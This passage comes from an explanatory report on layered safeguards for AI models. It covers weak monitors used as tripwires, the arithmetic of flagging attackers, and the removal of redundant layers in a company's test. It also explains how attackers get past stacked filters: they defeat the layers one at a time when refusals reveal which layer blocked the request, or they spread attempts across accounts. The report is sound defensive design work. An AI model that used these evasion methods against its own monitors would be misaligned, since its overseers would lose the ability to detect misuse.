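Under Sagan's assumption, a sixth guard makes the whole force useless, which is hard to believe, while under the mildest assumption more guards are nearly always worth having. Bunn also lists ways that having more guards helps. For example, guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and with a larger force, two people can be required to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. Theory alone can't show which assumption is right, so Bunn recommends testing with mock attacks designed by people outside the guard force.

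Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a generic security system in *How a System Backfires* and found that only shared failures made added guards counterproductive. Slacking wasted effort and made shared failures worse. Overconfidence did no harm by itself, but it left the system in a state where a shared failure could easily do a great deal of harm. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that an operator who has to choose among these problems should look for common causes of failure first.

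### What weak layers can do

A weak safeguard can help an operator identify attackers even if it blocks few of their attempts. The arguments for one strong layer are based only on how well a safeguard blocks attacks. Suppose a monitor flags only 5% of an attacker's attempts, which is far too few for a useful filter. If the flags are independent, an attacker who needs 100 attempts has a 0.6% chance of never being flagged, and an operator who reviews every account with three or more flags will catch 88% of such attackers.

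If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of an ordinary user's requests, the same rule would pick out about one such user in 6,700 over 100 requests. For a specialist whose harmless requests are flagged 1% of the time, the chance is 8%. Three flags should therefore lead to human review, not an automatic ban. The tripwire also works only if somebody responds before the attacker succeeds, which is the fuel-storage guidance's test of effectiveness. It does nothing against attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts or develop the attack on another model.

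Weak layers can also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, by an amount that depends on what the attacker can observe. Suppose each of three layers independently lets through one in ten variations of a request. An attacker who sees only that the system refused needs about 1,000 tries on average to get past all three. If the system reveals which layer blocked the request, and a change that defeats one layer keeps working, the attacker can defeat the layers one at a time in about 30 tries. An operator should therefore give the same refusal whichever layer caused it, though differences in timing may still reveal which layer it was.

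A safeguard that takes a thousand tries to get past would usually stop someone acting on a passing bad impulse, but a well-funded group could run that many in an afternoon. The case for weak layers is therefore strongest where most misuse is casual and the operator can monitor accounts and act against them. For catastrophic harms, where a single success may be enough, weak layers are a supplement to a strong one.

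### Taking a layer away

Operators add layers after incidents and seldom remove them. Kenexis advises plant engineers to use a single device if it meets both the safety target and the limit on needless shutdowns, and to consider redundancy only if it doesn't. To apply this advice to an existing stack, operators would switch off each layer in turn and repeat the tests.

When the farming company does this, it finds that its original guard model now adds little protection. With the guard, the revised stack answers 82 of the 2,500 harmful requests in the second half of the test set. Without it, the stack answers 87, and none of the three attackers does measurably better. The answer classifier now stops nearly everything that the guard used to stop. But the guard still adds 0.4 percentage points to the share of harmless requests refused, and a quarter of a second's delay. The company removes it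 and adjusts the answer classifier's threshold so that the classifier blocks more answers. This adds back 0.3 points of harmless refusals and reduces the number of harmful requests answered from 87 to 66.

The comparison with a looser threshold matters as much when removing layers as when adding them. Removing a layer nearly always increases misses a little, so a test that measures only misses will nearly always favour keeping it. A fair test also checks whether loosening another layer's threshold would prevent more misses for the same number of false refusals.

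A layer that changes the request or steers the model is a stronger candidate for removal than a detector, because it can do harm as well as fail to help. Alotaibi and Ahmed's costly safety prompt did nothing against the main attack, but it was the best single layer against the alternative one. An operator who had tested only the main attack would have removed the prompt without knowing that it worked against the other, which is a reason to run the whole set of attacks before removing any layer.

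Some layers are worth keeping even though they almost never catch anything. A rule that blocks one rare and catastrophic kind of request may show no benefit in a test of 2,500 requests, but if it refuses hardly anyone, keeping it does little harm. The operator should test such a layer on the cases it is meant to catch. If it misses those too, its main effect is to give people false confidence.
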